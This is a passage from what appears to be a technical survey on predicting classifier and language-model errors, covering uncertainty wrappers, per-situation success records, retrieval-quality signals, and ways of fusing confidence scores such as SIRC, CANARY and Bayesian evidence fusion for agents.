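MetaErr reaches the maximum possible accuracy in every row of the tables, and some rival scores exceed it. On CIFAR-100 at 40% coverage, for example, the energy score's reported accuracy is 58.6%, but the maximum is 57.9%. This points to a mistake in the calculation, so the tables can't show how well MetaErr works.

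The base classifiers were also unusually weak, with accuracies of 23.2% on CIFAR-100 and 19.6% on SVHN. About 19.6% of the SVHN test images show the digit 1, so a classifier that always answered "1" would do equally well. To predict the errors of such a classifier, a model would only need to recognize the digit 1.

In an experiment that does not depend on these tables, Totakura and Chakraborty let a classifier label new images for its own further training, and used MetaErr to select the labels most likely to be right. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images labelled at the start, the final accuracy was 47.4%, compared with 45.6% for the best rival method. The gain is small and comes from three runs, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.6 points, but it suggests that the image alone carries some information about errors.

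A meta-model like MetaErr becomes outdated when the base classifier changes. The retrained classifier may correctly classify images it used to get wrong, but MetaErr will keep flagging them until it is retrained too.

### The operating situation and the uncertainty wrapper

An uncertainty wrapper is software that surrounds a classifier and estimates the probability that its output is wrong, mainly from information about the situation. Kläs and Sembach introduced it in 2019, with traffic signs as the example. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how it works:

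1. A quality model turns measurements into quality factors, such as the amount of rain or dirt on the lens. The rain factor can come from a rain sensor or from a second neural network trained to recognize rain.
2. A decision tree divides situations into groups with similar error rates. It learns from past cases, with the quality factors as inputs and the correctness of the classifier's output as the target.
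3. For each leaf (final group) of the tree, the wrapper counts the errors on a separate set of calibration data. This set has to be representative of the conditions of use. The leaf's uncertainty is an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen level of confidence.
4. A scope check estimates the probability that the classifier is operating outside the conditions it was built for. It may compare the GPS position with fixed boundaries.
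5. The wrapper joins the results of steps 3 and 4 into one uncertainty.

Suppose the tree for a traffic-sign classifier has three leaves. The last column gives 99% upper confidence bounds. Each is the highest error rate at which there would still be at least a 1% chance of seeing as few errors as were observed.

| Leaf | Calibration images | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
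| Dry | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Rain by day | 400 | 40 | 10% | 14% |
| Rain by night | 50 | 5 | 10% | 24% |

The last two leaves have the same observed error rate, but the bound is much higher for the one with less data.

A cautious way to join the two results is to count every prediction outside the scope as wrong:

u = 1 − (1 − u_scope)(1 − u_quality)

Suppose it is raining by day and the car is close to the German border, with a 1% chance, based on the GPS reading, that it has already crossed. The uncertainty is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.86, or about 15%. Once the car has certainly crossed the border, the uncertainty is 100% in any weather. The classifier may still recognize many foreign signs, but the calibration data contain no evidence of how many.

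Because the tree has sharp boundaries, a tiny change in one factor can move a case to a leaf with a very different uncertainty. For example, the estimate may jump as the distance to a pedestrian increases from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. A fuzzy tree avoids this by sending a case down several branches and taking a weighted average of the uncertainties at the leaves. At the border between leaves with uncertainties of 2% and 8%, it can weight them equally and estimate 5%.

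Gerber and colleagues compared five smoother alternatives to the plain tree on simulated scenes with pedestrians. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. All five made the estimates change more smoothly, but they took longer to compute and were harder to interpret. Each also improved some components of the Brier score and worsened others. Random forests did best. The plain tree still seems reasonable where a domain expert has to check the rules.

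Context can also come from other inputs in the same sample. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built wrappers for networks that identify types of white blood cells from laser measurements. A blood sample contained about 65,000 measured events, mostly cells, and the wrapper used the other events as context for each one. The context factors included how densely other cells clustered around a cell's measured values and what share of the cells in its cluster had the same label.

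These factors helped only slightly. For lymphocytes, the Brier score fell from 0.00311 with the raw measurements as quality factors to 0.00286 after adding the classifier's own label, and to 0.00279 after also adding density. The context factors did not help for B cells and T cells, which the networks already identified very accurately. For natural killer cells, where the network made more errors, combining density and cluster agreement worked best. The 2.3 million calibration events came from only 33 healthy donors, so the bounds may not hold for patients with unusual blood.

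The scope can also change. Kläs notes that Germany introduced, altered or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. A GPS check would still place the car within the permitted region, even though the classifier would not have been trained on some of the signs now there. Recording the date of the training data as a scope factor would help. A missing GPS signal, as in a tunnel, is easier to handle because the wrapper can use the last known position and raise u_scope as that position ages.

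### Rare situations

A low overall error rate can hide a situation in which the system nearly always fails. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, address this by keeping a separate record for every combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn or dusk. For each combination, they count successes and failures and add one of each as a starting assumption:

expected success rate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

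They applied this to a network that finds people, cars and other objects in images from a large driving dataset. Each case here is a person in an image, and a success means the network found that person. The rates therefore measure missed people rather than wrong labels, but the same counting works for a classifier.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
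| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The foggy case contributes 22 of 24,650 people, so it has almost no effect on the overall rate. Even with only 22 cases, the difference is too large to be due to chance if the cases are independent. An exact 95% interval for 5 successes in 22 cases runs from 8% to 45%. However, several of these people may appear in the same few images, so a single very dark scene could account for many of the misses.

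An uncertainty wrapper could overlook this situation too. Groß's group required at least 200 calibration images per leaf, so 22 foggy images could not have formed their own. The tree would merge them with a larger group, whose bound might be far too low for fog. Keeping a separate record for each combination of conditions avoids this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five conditions with four values each give 1,024 combinations, and 24,650 cases spread evenly over them would leave about 24 for each. With so little data, the starting assumption affects the estimate. The network missed the truck in the one case of a truck in fog at night, yet the expected success rate is still 33%.

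The record can also contain cases from the wrong situation. Suppose 1% of the clear daytime results were mislabeled as fog at dawn or dusk. This would add about 28 successes and 15 failures to the foggy record and raise its expected success rate from 25% to 51%. The estimate would also look better supported because it would rest on 65 cases. If the system is unsure about the conditions, CUBICS divides each result between the possible situations. For example, if the classifier fails when the probability of fog is 80%, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the foggy record and 0.2 to the other.

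Herd and colleagues also note that CUBICS never discounts old results. If an update makes the detector worse, thousands of earlier successes will hide the change for a long time. An engineer can avoid this by starting a new record after each update or by giving recent cases more weight. Separate success rates for each situation also matter for calibration, because a score can be accurate on average but wrong in each situation.

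### Earlier frames of the same object

The basic wrapper treats each image separately, but a car's camera takes many images of a sign as the car approaches. Groß and colleagues extended the wrapper with a buffer that stores the labels and uncertainties of the earlier images. The system outputs the most frequent label so far, or the most recent one if there is a tie. A second decision tree estimates the uncertainty of this combined label from the current quality factors and four numbers computed from the buffer.

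Suppose the labels in four frames are 80, 30, 80 and 80, and the basic wrapper gave them uncertainties of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The combined label is 80, and the four numbers are:

| Number | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of frames that agree with the combined label | 3/4 |
| Number of frames | 4 |
| Number of different labels | 2 |
| Sum of (1 − uncertainty) over the frames that agree | 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.6 |

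Simpler rules combine the uncertainties directly. Multiplying them gives 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0008, which would mean the label is almost certainly right. This is correct only if errors in different frames are independent, but a dirty lens or a damaged sign affects every frame. The product even falls when a frame disagrees, as the second one does here. Taking the lowest uncertainty gives 0.1, and taking the highest gives 0.4.

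In the test, each series had ten frames. The classifier mislabelled 7.9% of the individual images. With the majority vote, the error rate was 5.6% on average and 3.7% at the tenth frame. The Brier scores show how good the uncertainty estimates were:

| Label | Uncertainty estimate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame | Basic wrapper | 0.0661 |
| Majority vote | Basic wrapper | 0.0498 |
| Majority vote | Product | 0.0490 |
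| Majority vote | Lowest | 0.0481 |
| Majority vote | Highest | 0.0588 |
| Majority vote | Time-series wrapper | 0.0356 |

Part of the drop in Brier score from 0.0661 to 0.0356 comes from the vote, which reduces errors. A fair comparison must use methods that judge the same labels. In that comparison, the time-series wrapper lowered the score from 0.0498 to 0.0356, and it needed only two of its four numbers, the share of agreeing frames and the sum of certainties. The product scored slightly better than the basic wrapper but was badly overconfident.

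For 66% of the cases, the time-series wrapper gave an upper bound of 0.72% on the error rate, at a confidence level of 99.9%. Standard formulas for such bounds assume that cases are independent, but the ten images in each series show the same sign, and each series appears 28 times with different artificial weather. The real confidence level is therefore probably below 99.9%, although the test showed no overconfidence.

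The first frame has no history, and with two frames the vote always equals the latest label. History is harmful if the tracking software mistakes two signs for one. Three frames showing a 30 limit would then outvote the first frames showing an 80 limit, and agreement among the old frames would make the wrong label look reliable. The experiment could not include such mistakes because the dataset already groups the images by sign.

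### Retrieved documents

When a language model answers from a retrieved document, its accuracy depends on the quality of that document. Liu and colleagues measured this on TriviaQA with three kinds of documents. The correct ones were the dataset's own evidence, the incorrect ones were texts in which a language model had replaced the right answer with a wrong one throughout, and the irrelevant ones belonged to other questions. LLaMA 3 8B answered 71% of the questions correctly without a document, 89% with the correct one, 36% with the incorrect one and 58% with the irrelevant one.

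They then tested whether the model's activations could tell these documents apart. For this they combined two scores from earlier work. The external-context score measures how closely the answer follows the document:

1. For each token of the answer, find the document tokens that receive the most attention, meaning the largest weights when the model combines information from earlier tokens.
2. Average the vectors that represent these document tokens.
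3. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and the answer token's hidden state in the final layer.
4. Average the result over the whole answer.

The parametric-knowledge score is meant to measure how much the answer depends on knowledge stored in the model's weights. It applies the logit lens just before and just after the feedforward part of each layer and measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. The measure of difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when they are identical. The combined score is

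Ψ = external-context score − λ × parametric-knowledge score

where λ brings the two to the same average size. A high Ψ suggests that the answer came mainly from the document.

For each question, Liu and colleagues checked whether Ψ was higher with the correct document than with a bad one. They also used the two confidence prompts described earlier and checked whether the correct document raised the stated confidence more than the bad one did. Finally, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the right answer, which a system in use could not do because it does not know the right answer. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each method favoured the correct document, averaged over four Llama and Qwen models.

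| Correct document compared with | Prompt after answering | Prompt before answering | Ψ | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect document | 19.9 | 21.4 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
| Irrelevant document | 65.9 | 78.6 | 84.3 | 76.6 |

On incorrect documents, the prompts scored far below the 50% that guessing would give. However, a comparison counted as a success only if the difference was above zero, so equal ratings counted as failures. Such ties were probably common, because models often give round numbers such as 90 and a document with a wrong answer can sound as convincing as the original. Two values of Ψ are almost never equal, so the activations were hardly affected by this rule. They clearly did contain information about the documents, but the gap of nearly 60 points exaggerates their advantage over prompting.

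The experiment is also of limited practical use because it compared two documents for the same question and did not test whether a single threshold for Ψ would work across questions. A system in use usually has to judge the documents it retrieved without knowing which is correct. The models could also answer many of these questions from memory, so Ψ may have detected a conflict between the document and stored knowledge. If so, it would fail on facts the model does not know, which are the main reason to retrieve documents.

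An outdated document is particularly hard to detect. A page that names last year's champion answers the question completely and may agree with what the model learned in training. The sufficiency check described at the start would accept it, and Ψ could be high. A system can catch some of these cases by storing each document's date and treating its age as a separate signal. If the search returns nothing, the meta-model should receive that as a signal too, since the model then has to answer from memory.

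### The record on similar inputs

A classifier's past record can also be broken down by kind of input. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) use a reference set of questions with the language model's answers already marked. A separate model turns each question into a vector, and for a new question the method finds the 20 reference questions with the most similar vectors. It then computes 44 numbers: whether the language model was right on each of these neighbours, how similar each neighbour is, and the mean and standard deviation of both lists.

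If 18 of the 20 neighbours had correct answers, the new answer is more likely to be right than if only 8 did. This record should count for less when the neighbours are less similar to the new question. A question about a topic missing from the reference set still has 20 nearest neighbours, but they are all far away.

Mbacke and colleagues trained logistic regression and random forests on these numbers and the model's stated confidence in its answer. They also tried adding semantic entropy and two similar scores, which require 20 extra answers per question. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-4.1. For each kind of score, they reported the best variant they tried.

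| Questions | Stated confidence | Stated confidence and neighbours | Best semantic score | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.743 | 0.747 | 0.645 | 0.770 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 0.715 | 0.735 | 0.709 | 0.774 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.895 | 0.894 | 0.653 | 0.911 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.632 | 0.667 | 0.769 | 0.782 |

The neighbours alone added little. Across four datasets and three sizes of GPT-4.1, they changed the AUROC by −0.001 to +0.035, with an average gain of 0.015. The larger gains in the last column came from using several signals together. Mbacke and colleagues did not report results for the other scores combined without the neighbours, so the neighbours' share of those gains is unknown.

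The gains may be small because similar questions can differ greatly in difficulty. "What is the capital of Austria?" and "What is the capital of Australia?" are close in wording and topic, but people often get the second wrong, and a model may too. Giving the meta-model the question's full vector did not help consistently either. The record is probably more useful where errors cluster by topic, for example if a model is good at general chemistry and poor at a company's internal product codes.

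Neighbourhood features take little compute because they need no further answers from the model, but someone has to mark the reference answers. If the marker wrongly rejects answers in a certain format, every new question near those answers will get a score that is too low. The marks also apply to only one version of the model, so when a provider replaces the model behind the same name, the engineer has to run the reference questions again. Training on the records of many models, which a later section covers, is one way to reduce this dependence on a single version.

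## Combining the signals into one score

The output, the activations, the input and the context each give partial evidence about a prediction, and they come in very different forms. The top probability is one number, a hidden state may have 4,096, and a GPS check gives a yes or a no. Fusion means joining such signals into a single score. Most published methods use one of four designs:

| Design | How it works | When it fits |
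|---|---|---|
| One meta-model | All features go into a single model | A few dozen features at most, hundreds of errors, and signals that affect each other |
| Stacking | Each source gets its own model, and a small second model combines their scores | Sources of very different size, such as activations and a few output scores |
| Fixed rule with one tuned weight | A formula adjusts a strong score using a weaker one | A good baseline, one extra signal and few labelled errors |
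| Bayesian updating | Each piece of evidence raises or lowers a starting probability | Evidence that arrives in steps or is often missing, or only a few dozen labelled cases |

Some systems mix these designs. The uncertainty wrapper, for example, uses a single decision tree for the quality factors and a fixed formula to add the scope check.

### One meta-model for all features

The most direct method is to join all the features into one vector and train a single model on it. The model can then learn how signals interact; a decision tree, for example, can learn that blur matters only when the top two classes have similar scores. This works well with a few features of each kind, but a long activation vector can outweigh a handful of output scores.

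Suppose a random forest receives 4 output scores and 4,096 activations as features. At each split, it often considers only a random subset of them, whose size is typically the square root of the total number of features, or 64 here. Only about 6% of the splits could then use an output score.

Logistic regression has a similar problem when it penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Suppose one output score carries the same information as each of 100 activations, and the total weight on that information has to be 1. If the output score gets all the weight, the penalty is 1. If each activation gets a weight of 0.01, the penalty is only 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. The model will therefore rely mostly on the activations, even if the output score would be more reliable in new conditions. Dividing each activation by √100 = 10 removes this advantage, because each weight then has to be 0.1 and the penalty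 is 100 × 0.1² = 1. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* uses this scaling, dividing each block of standardized numerical features by the square root of its length.

Compression can remove the output scores almost entirely, because principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the features vary most, and a few output scores add very little to the total variation. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, early versions of the combined probe compressed 24,576 hidden-state features together with a handful of surface features, such as token probabilities. On the first 170 questions, the surface features kept 0.011% of the weight, and the combined probe scored like one that used only hidden states. That result doesn't show that the surface features were useless, since the compression had removed almost all of their influence.

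The remedy was to compress only the hidden states and then add the other features. On a later set of logic questions, the hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.683, and token probabilities combined with facts about the question had 0.681. Using both groups of features with the corrected method raised the AUROC to 0.734.

### Stacking

Stacking avoids swamping by reducing each source to one score before combining them:

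1. For each source, choose a model that predicts from that source's features whether the classifier is right. Each model can have its own penalty strength.
2. Divide the meta-model's training data into parts, for example three. Score each part with models trained on the other two. This is cross-fitting.
3. Train a logistic regression to predict correctness from the cross-fitted scores.
4. Retrain each source's model on all the training data, and pass its scores for new items to the logistic regression.

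Without cross-fitting, the second-level logistic regression would be trained on the probe's scores for the same items the probe was trained on. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit those items perfectly, so the regression would give it nearly all the weight. Cross-fitted scores show how well the probe does on items it was not trained on.

The scores should be log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because the logistic regression adds them up. Suppose the output model gives an answer log-odds of 2.0, the activation probe −0.5 and the context model 1.0. With fitted weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 and a constant of −0.2, the total is 1.6 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.5, or a probability of 0.82.

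*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* stacks six models for multiple-choice questions. One uses the chosen letter, another uses surface features such as the length of the options, and a third uses the text of the chosen option. The fourth uses the token probabilities and the agreement between samples, the fifth uses the question with its options, and the sixth uses the hidden state. Each model outputs one number, so the second level receives only six, although the hidden state of one of the language models has 3,584.

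With so few inputs, the second level can learn from about a hundred errors, but the models below it may need many more. Stacking also loses some interactions, because once the input model has reduced the image to one score, the logistic regression can only add this score to the others. An engineer who expects blur to matter mainly in close decisions can add the product of blur and closeness as an extra input.

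### Fusing four output signals

When there are only a few signals, logistic regression can combine them directly. In *SpatialUQ*, Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this on a network that looks for 14 diseases in chest X-rays. They fed it the whole image and five enlarged crops (the four quarters and the centre), then averaged the five crop predictions. Their main signal, the multicrop uncertainty score (MUS), is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between this average and the prediction for the whole image. The other three signals are the average absolute difference between those two predictions, the entropy, and one minus the top probability.

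An X-ray counted as a failure if the Brier score of its predicted probabilities was in the worst quarter of the 25,596 test images. The fusion of all four signals detected failures with an AUROC of 0.832, compared with 0.813 for an ensemble of five networks. The table shows how each signal did alone and how the fusion did without it.

| Signal | AUROC alone | Fusion without this signal |
|---|---|---|
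| Entropy | 0.177 | 0.788 |
| Absolute difference | 0.790 | 0.825 |
| MUS | 0.784 | 0.827 |
| One minus top probability | 0.401 | 0.831 |

Entropy looks like the worst signal when used alone, but its AUROC of 0.177 is far from the chance level of 0.5. If low entropy rather than high entropy counts as a warning, the AUROC becomes 0.823, only 0.009 below the fusion of all four signals. Logistic regression can reverse a signal by giving it a negative weight, so most of the fusion's performance may come from reversed entropy. Mahbub and colleagues instead describe entropy's standalone result as close to chance and attribute the fusion's gains to signals that catch different failures.

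This also makes the fitted weights risky to reuse. Mahbub and colleagues blame the training loss, which made the X-ray network overconfident. On three ImageNet classifiers, entropy had its usual direction, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.90, so giving it a negative weight would have been harmful. Fusions fitted separately for each classifier reached AUROCs of 0.917 to 0.937, 0.004 to 0.023 higher than the top probability alone.

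MUS and the absolute difference compare the same two predictions, and Mahbub and colleagues prove that the absolute difference can never exceed √(2 × MUS). When one signal is removed, the other largely replaces it, so the small drops for each do not show that the crops are unimportant. Measuring what the crops contribute requires removing both signals at once.

### SIRC

A fixed rule needs fewer labelled cases because its form is chosen in advance. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, designed one for systems that should reject both misclassified images and images of unknown classes. A detector built only for unknown classes can work against this goal. With a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, the energy score separated known from unknown classes better than the MSP did, but only because it gave misclassified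 images of known classes, which the system should reject, scores closer to those of correctly classified images.

Their rule, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), keeps a softmax score such as the MSP as the main score, S₁. The secondary score, S₂, should help to detect unfamiliar images but need not separate right from wrong predictions on familiar ones. One example is the sum of the absolute values of the features. Another is the negative length of the residual, which is the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of variation. The combined score is

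C = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

where S₁ᵐᵃˣ is the highest possible value of S₁, which is 1 for the MSP. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average of S₂ on familiar images, and b to 1 divided by the standard deviation. The rule therefore needs no examples of unfamiliar images. For an image with an MSP of 0.9, it gives the following results:

| Secondary score | Multiplier | C | MSP with the same C at an average S₂ |
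|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.05 | −0.105 | 0.90 |
| 3 standard deviations below | 2.00 | −0.200 | 0.81 |
| 5 standard deviations below | 8.39 | −0.839 | 0.20 |

For ordinary images the multiplier stays close to 1, so the MSP determines their order. Simpler rules may not preserve it. Suppose two familiar images have MSPs of 0.9 and 0.8 and secondary scores (S₂) of 10 and 12, and the difference in S₂ is unrelated to errors. Multiplying the scores gives 9.0 and 9.6, which ranks the less reliable image first. Adding 100 to both values of S₂ provides no new information, but the products become 99.0 and 89.6, which reverses the order. A weighted sum gives the same order whatever constant is added to S₂, but irrelevant variation in S₂ can still reorder familiar images.

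SIRC multiplies 1 − MSP by a factor that depends on the secondary score, so the secondary score has little effect when the MSP is close to 1. An image with an MSP of 0.999 and a secondary score five standard deviations below average gets a SIRC score of −0.008. It still ranks above an image with an MSP of 0.99 and an average secondary score, which gets −0.0105.

In a follow-up paper, *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, Xia and Bouganis (2024) found that a secondary score may help with one kind of unfamiliar image but not another. They also extended the rule to use several secondary scores at once.

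### CANARY

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, also adds an activation signal to the MSP, but it compares each image with the training images of its predicted class. It is motivated by a limitation of the MSP, which can stay almost the same when the features change. In the traffic-sign example, the features (2, 1, 0) gave an MSP of 0.844. Raising the first feature by 0.1 and the second by 0.16 increases the MSP to 0.864. Lowering the first by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.16 changes the features by the same distance and changes all three logits, but the MSP only falls to 0.842.

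For a given image, the MSP responds to small feature changes in only one direction, that of its gradient. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 features, small changes in the 767 directions perpendicular to the gradient have almost no effect. These directions vary from image to image because the gradient does, and larger changes along them can still affect the MSP. The limitation applies even if the logits preserve everything in the features, because the MSP reduces all the logits to one number.

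Shin and Kim compared several distance scores, first alone and then fused with the MSP. Alone, scores based on distance from the predicted class's training images had an AUROC 5.6 points higher than scores based on distance from all training images. After fusion, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. Shin and Kim call this conditional redundancy, because the distance partly measures how clearly the image belongs to its class, which the MSP already measures. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, distance from the predicted class still helped, while distance from all classes made the fused score worse for ViT-B/16.

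CANARY needs no further training of the network. It computes its score as follows:

1. Take the last-layer feature vectors f of the training images that the network labels correctly. Compute their mean μ and use PCA to find the 512 directions V in which they vary most.
2. Remove those directions from each vector. The residual is r = (I − VVᵀ)(f − μ), where I is the identity matrix. For ViT-B/16, it has 256 dimensions.
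3. For a new image, find the distance from its residual to the 100th-nearest training residual of the predicted class.
4. Convert both signals to percentiles among correctly labelled validation images. The residual score s_r is the share of those images with a larger distance, and s_m is the share whose MSP is no higher than that of the new image.
5. Combine the percentiles:

S = w ln(s_m) + (1 − w) ln(s_r)

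The percentiles put a distance and a probability on the same scale. The weight w is the only number tuned for each network, and clean validation images are enough to tune it.

Suppose w is 0.9, and the classifier labels two images:

| Image | s_m | s_r | 0.9 ln(s_m) | 0.1 ln(s_r) | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.46 | −0.39 | −0.85 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.70 | −0.72 | −0.04 | −0.75 |

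The MSP ranks A first, but the fused score ranks B first because A's residual is farther from its class than those of 98% of the correct validation images. The logarithm causes this reversal by turning a very low percentile into a large penalty. A weighted average of the percentiles themselves would give A 0.54 and B 0.48, leaving A first. A would also stay first in the fused score, with −0.68 against −0.78, if the weight were 0.95, the value that Shin and Kim found for ViT-B/16.

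If the distance exceeds every distance in the validation set, s_r is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Adding one to both the count and the total before dividing avoids this.

### How much CANARY gains

Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet networks in 77 settings each: 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, ImageNet-A, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. CANARY matched or beat the MSP in 382 of the 385 cases on e-AURC, a ranking measure covered in a later section. On AUROC, it did so in 379 cases, and the largest drop was 0.0002. The table gives the AUROC, and its last three columns show averages over the 77 settings. SIRC uses the length of the residual as its secondary score.

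| Network | MSP, clean images | CANARY's w | MSP | SIRC | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8471 | 0.8545 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8407 | 0.8401 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8533 | 0.8576 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8316 | 0.8377 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8317 | 0.8406 |

The gains are small. Out of every 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction, CANARY orders about 8 more correctly on ViT-B/16 and about 88 more on EfficientNet-B4. The 385 settings are far from independent, because 75 of each network's 77 use the same photographs with different corruptions. The 382 successes are therefore much weaker evidence than 382 independent ones would be, but they are still good evidence that CANARY seldom does harm.

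SIRC matched or beat the MSP on e-AURC in 289 settings, but its AUROC fell by up to 0.039. The test did not include images of unknown classes, which SIRC was designed to reject.

CANARY's gain was larger where the MSP was worse on clean images, a pattern Shin and Kim call the headroom law. To control for architecture, they compared two differently fine-tuned versions of ViT-B/16. The version with a clean AUROC of 0.878 gained 0.0008, and the one with 0.865 gained 0.0042. The pattern is only a rough guide across datasets, since a CIFAR-100 network with about the same clean AUROC as the ImageNet ResNet-50 gained more than three times as much. Still, an engineer can first measure the MSP's AUROC on clean images. If it is already about 0.88, storing roughly 0.6 gigabytes of training residuals may not be worthwhile.

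Most distance scores did poorly without the MSP. On ViT-B/16, a nearest-neighbour distance that ignored the predicted class had an average AUROC of 0.494, the Mahalanobis distance 0.423 and the trust score 0.826. A few scores did very well in particular settings. fDBD, which measures how close the features are to the boundaries between classes, beat CANARY on all five networks on ImageNet-R, but in other settings its AUROC was up to 0.066 below that of the MSP. It might be the better choice if most inputs will be images like those in ImageNet-R, but CANARY is safer when the kind of shift is unknown.

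Removing the main directions seems to matter less than Shin and Kim's theory suggests. They argue that a distance in the complete feature space mostly repeats the MSP and that only the residual adds new information. Yet the fused AUROC varied by at most 0.0021 as they changed the number of removed directions from none (the complete feature space) to 90% of the total. They attribute this to fusion discounting the redundant part. If so, removing the directions mainly saves storage.

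CANARY cannot detect an error when the input looks typical of the wrong class. If fog makes an 80 speed-limit sign look like an ordinary 30 sign, its features may lie in the middle of those from the 30-sign training images, and both s_m and s_r will be high. Context, such as clear earlier frames that showed an 80 sign, could still reveal the error.

### Bayesian updating

Bayesian fusion starts from a prior probability that the prediction is right and updates it with each piece of evidence. In log-odds form, the updates are sums:

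log-odds after the evidence = prior log-odds + Σ ln(P(evidence | right) / P(evidence | wrong))

Each ratio compares how often the evidence occurs in right and wrong cases. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

*Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (Vazhentsev, Mazanov et al., 2026) applies this to agents, which are language models that complete a task in several steps using tools such as a search engine or a code runner. The prior is the base rate of success. The evidence consists of tool feedback, such as whether a search returned new documents, and generation uncertainty, such as low token probabilities or low stated confidence.

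Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of its runs, so the prior log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. A check passes in 90% of successful runs and 50% of failed ones. High generation uncertainty occurs in 20% of successful runs and 40% of failed ones.

| Evidence | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Check passed | ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 |
| Check failed | ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 |
| High generation uncertainty | ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 |

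A run that passes the check but has high uncertainty has log-odds of 0.405 + 0.588 − 0.693 = 0.300, or a 57% chance of success. If it fails the check with the same uncertainty, the chance is 13%.

The simple sum assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent among successful runs and among failed runs. Otherwise it counts the same information more than once. Vazhentsev and colleagues calculated this error for an idealized case in which the uncertainty scores of K steps follow normal distributions and every pair has a correlation of ρ. In that case, the sum is too large by a factor of 1 + (K − 1)ρ. With ten steps and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. Starting from even odds, evidence that justifies a probability of 62% would instead produce a probability of 94%.

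A second version, Structured Bayesian Fusion, therefore rescales the evidence from earlier steps, treats the final step separately and adds the number of steps as evidence. It still cannot fully correct the error, because it uses the same rescaling for runs of every length, while the factor depends on the number of steps, K.

Their tests covered 15 sets of coding, retrieval and interactive tasks. They measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Structured Bayesian Fusion averaged 0.450, and logistic regression, the best baseline, averaged 0.424. The simple sum beat the structured version on coding (0.338 against 0.306) but did worse on interactive tasks.

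Tool feedback helped only when it was informative. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several searches, it raised the ratio for stated confidence from 0.320 to 0.443. On CRAG, another retrieval test, the feedback did not record whether a search found new documents. It ranked runs no better than chance, and adding it made the score worse.

Bayesian fusion's main advantage was that it needed little data. The simple version did well with 30 to 50 labelled runs, while logistic regression was close to random with fewer than 50 and typically needed about 200 to catch up. Both methods add up the signals' contributions, but logistic regression fits all its weights together, which lets it discount overlapping signals but requires more data. Joint fitting may also tie the weights to one model or set of tools. When either changed, logistic regression lost much of its ranking ability, while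 the simple Bayesian version lost almost none.

Bayesian fusion and logistic regression both ranked runs almost at random when moved between very different domains, from household tasks in a simulated home to software engineering or the reverse. With 10 to 15 labelled runs from the new domain, Bayesian fusion did better than the plain uncertainty scores, but logistic regression did not.

### A prior from the input

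The prior can also depend on the individual input. *FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images. Its prior for the uncertainty u comes from the spread of probabilistic embeddings of the image and the question. This spread should be larger for ambiguous inputs. The evidence comes from 50 sampled answers. If their hidden states span a large volume, the answers differ in meaning and the estimated uncertainty rises.

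Both parts are normal distributions, so the updated mean is a weighted average of their means, with each part's weight equal to 1 divided by its variance. If the prior has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.04, and the answers give an estimate of 0.6 with a variance of 0.01, the weights are 25 and 100, and the updated mean is (25 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.6) / 125 = 0.52.

FUSE had AUROCs of 0.883, 0.761 and 0.796 on three sets of questions. UMPIRE, which uses only the sampled answers, had 0.862, 0.750 and 0.773. The prior may not have produced this gain, because FUSE also gives more weight to sampled answers with low token probabilities. Without that weighting, its AUROCs were 0.864, 0.750 and 0.774, almost the same as UMPIRE's.

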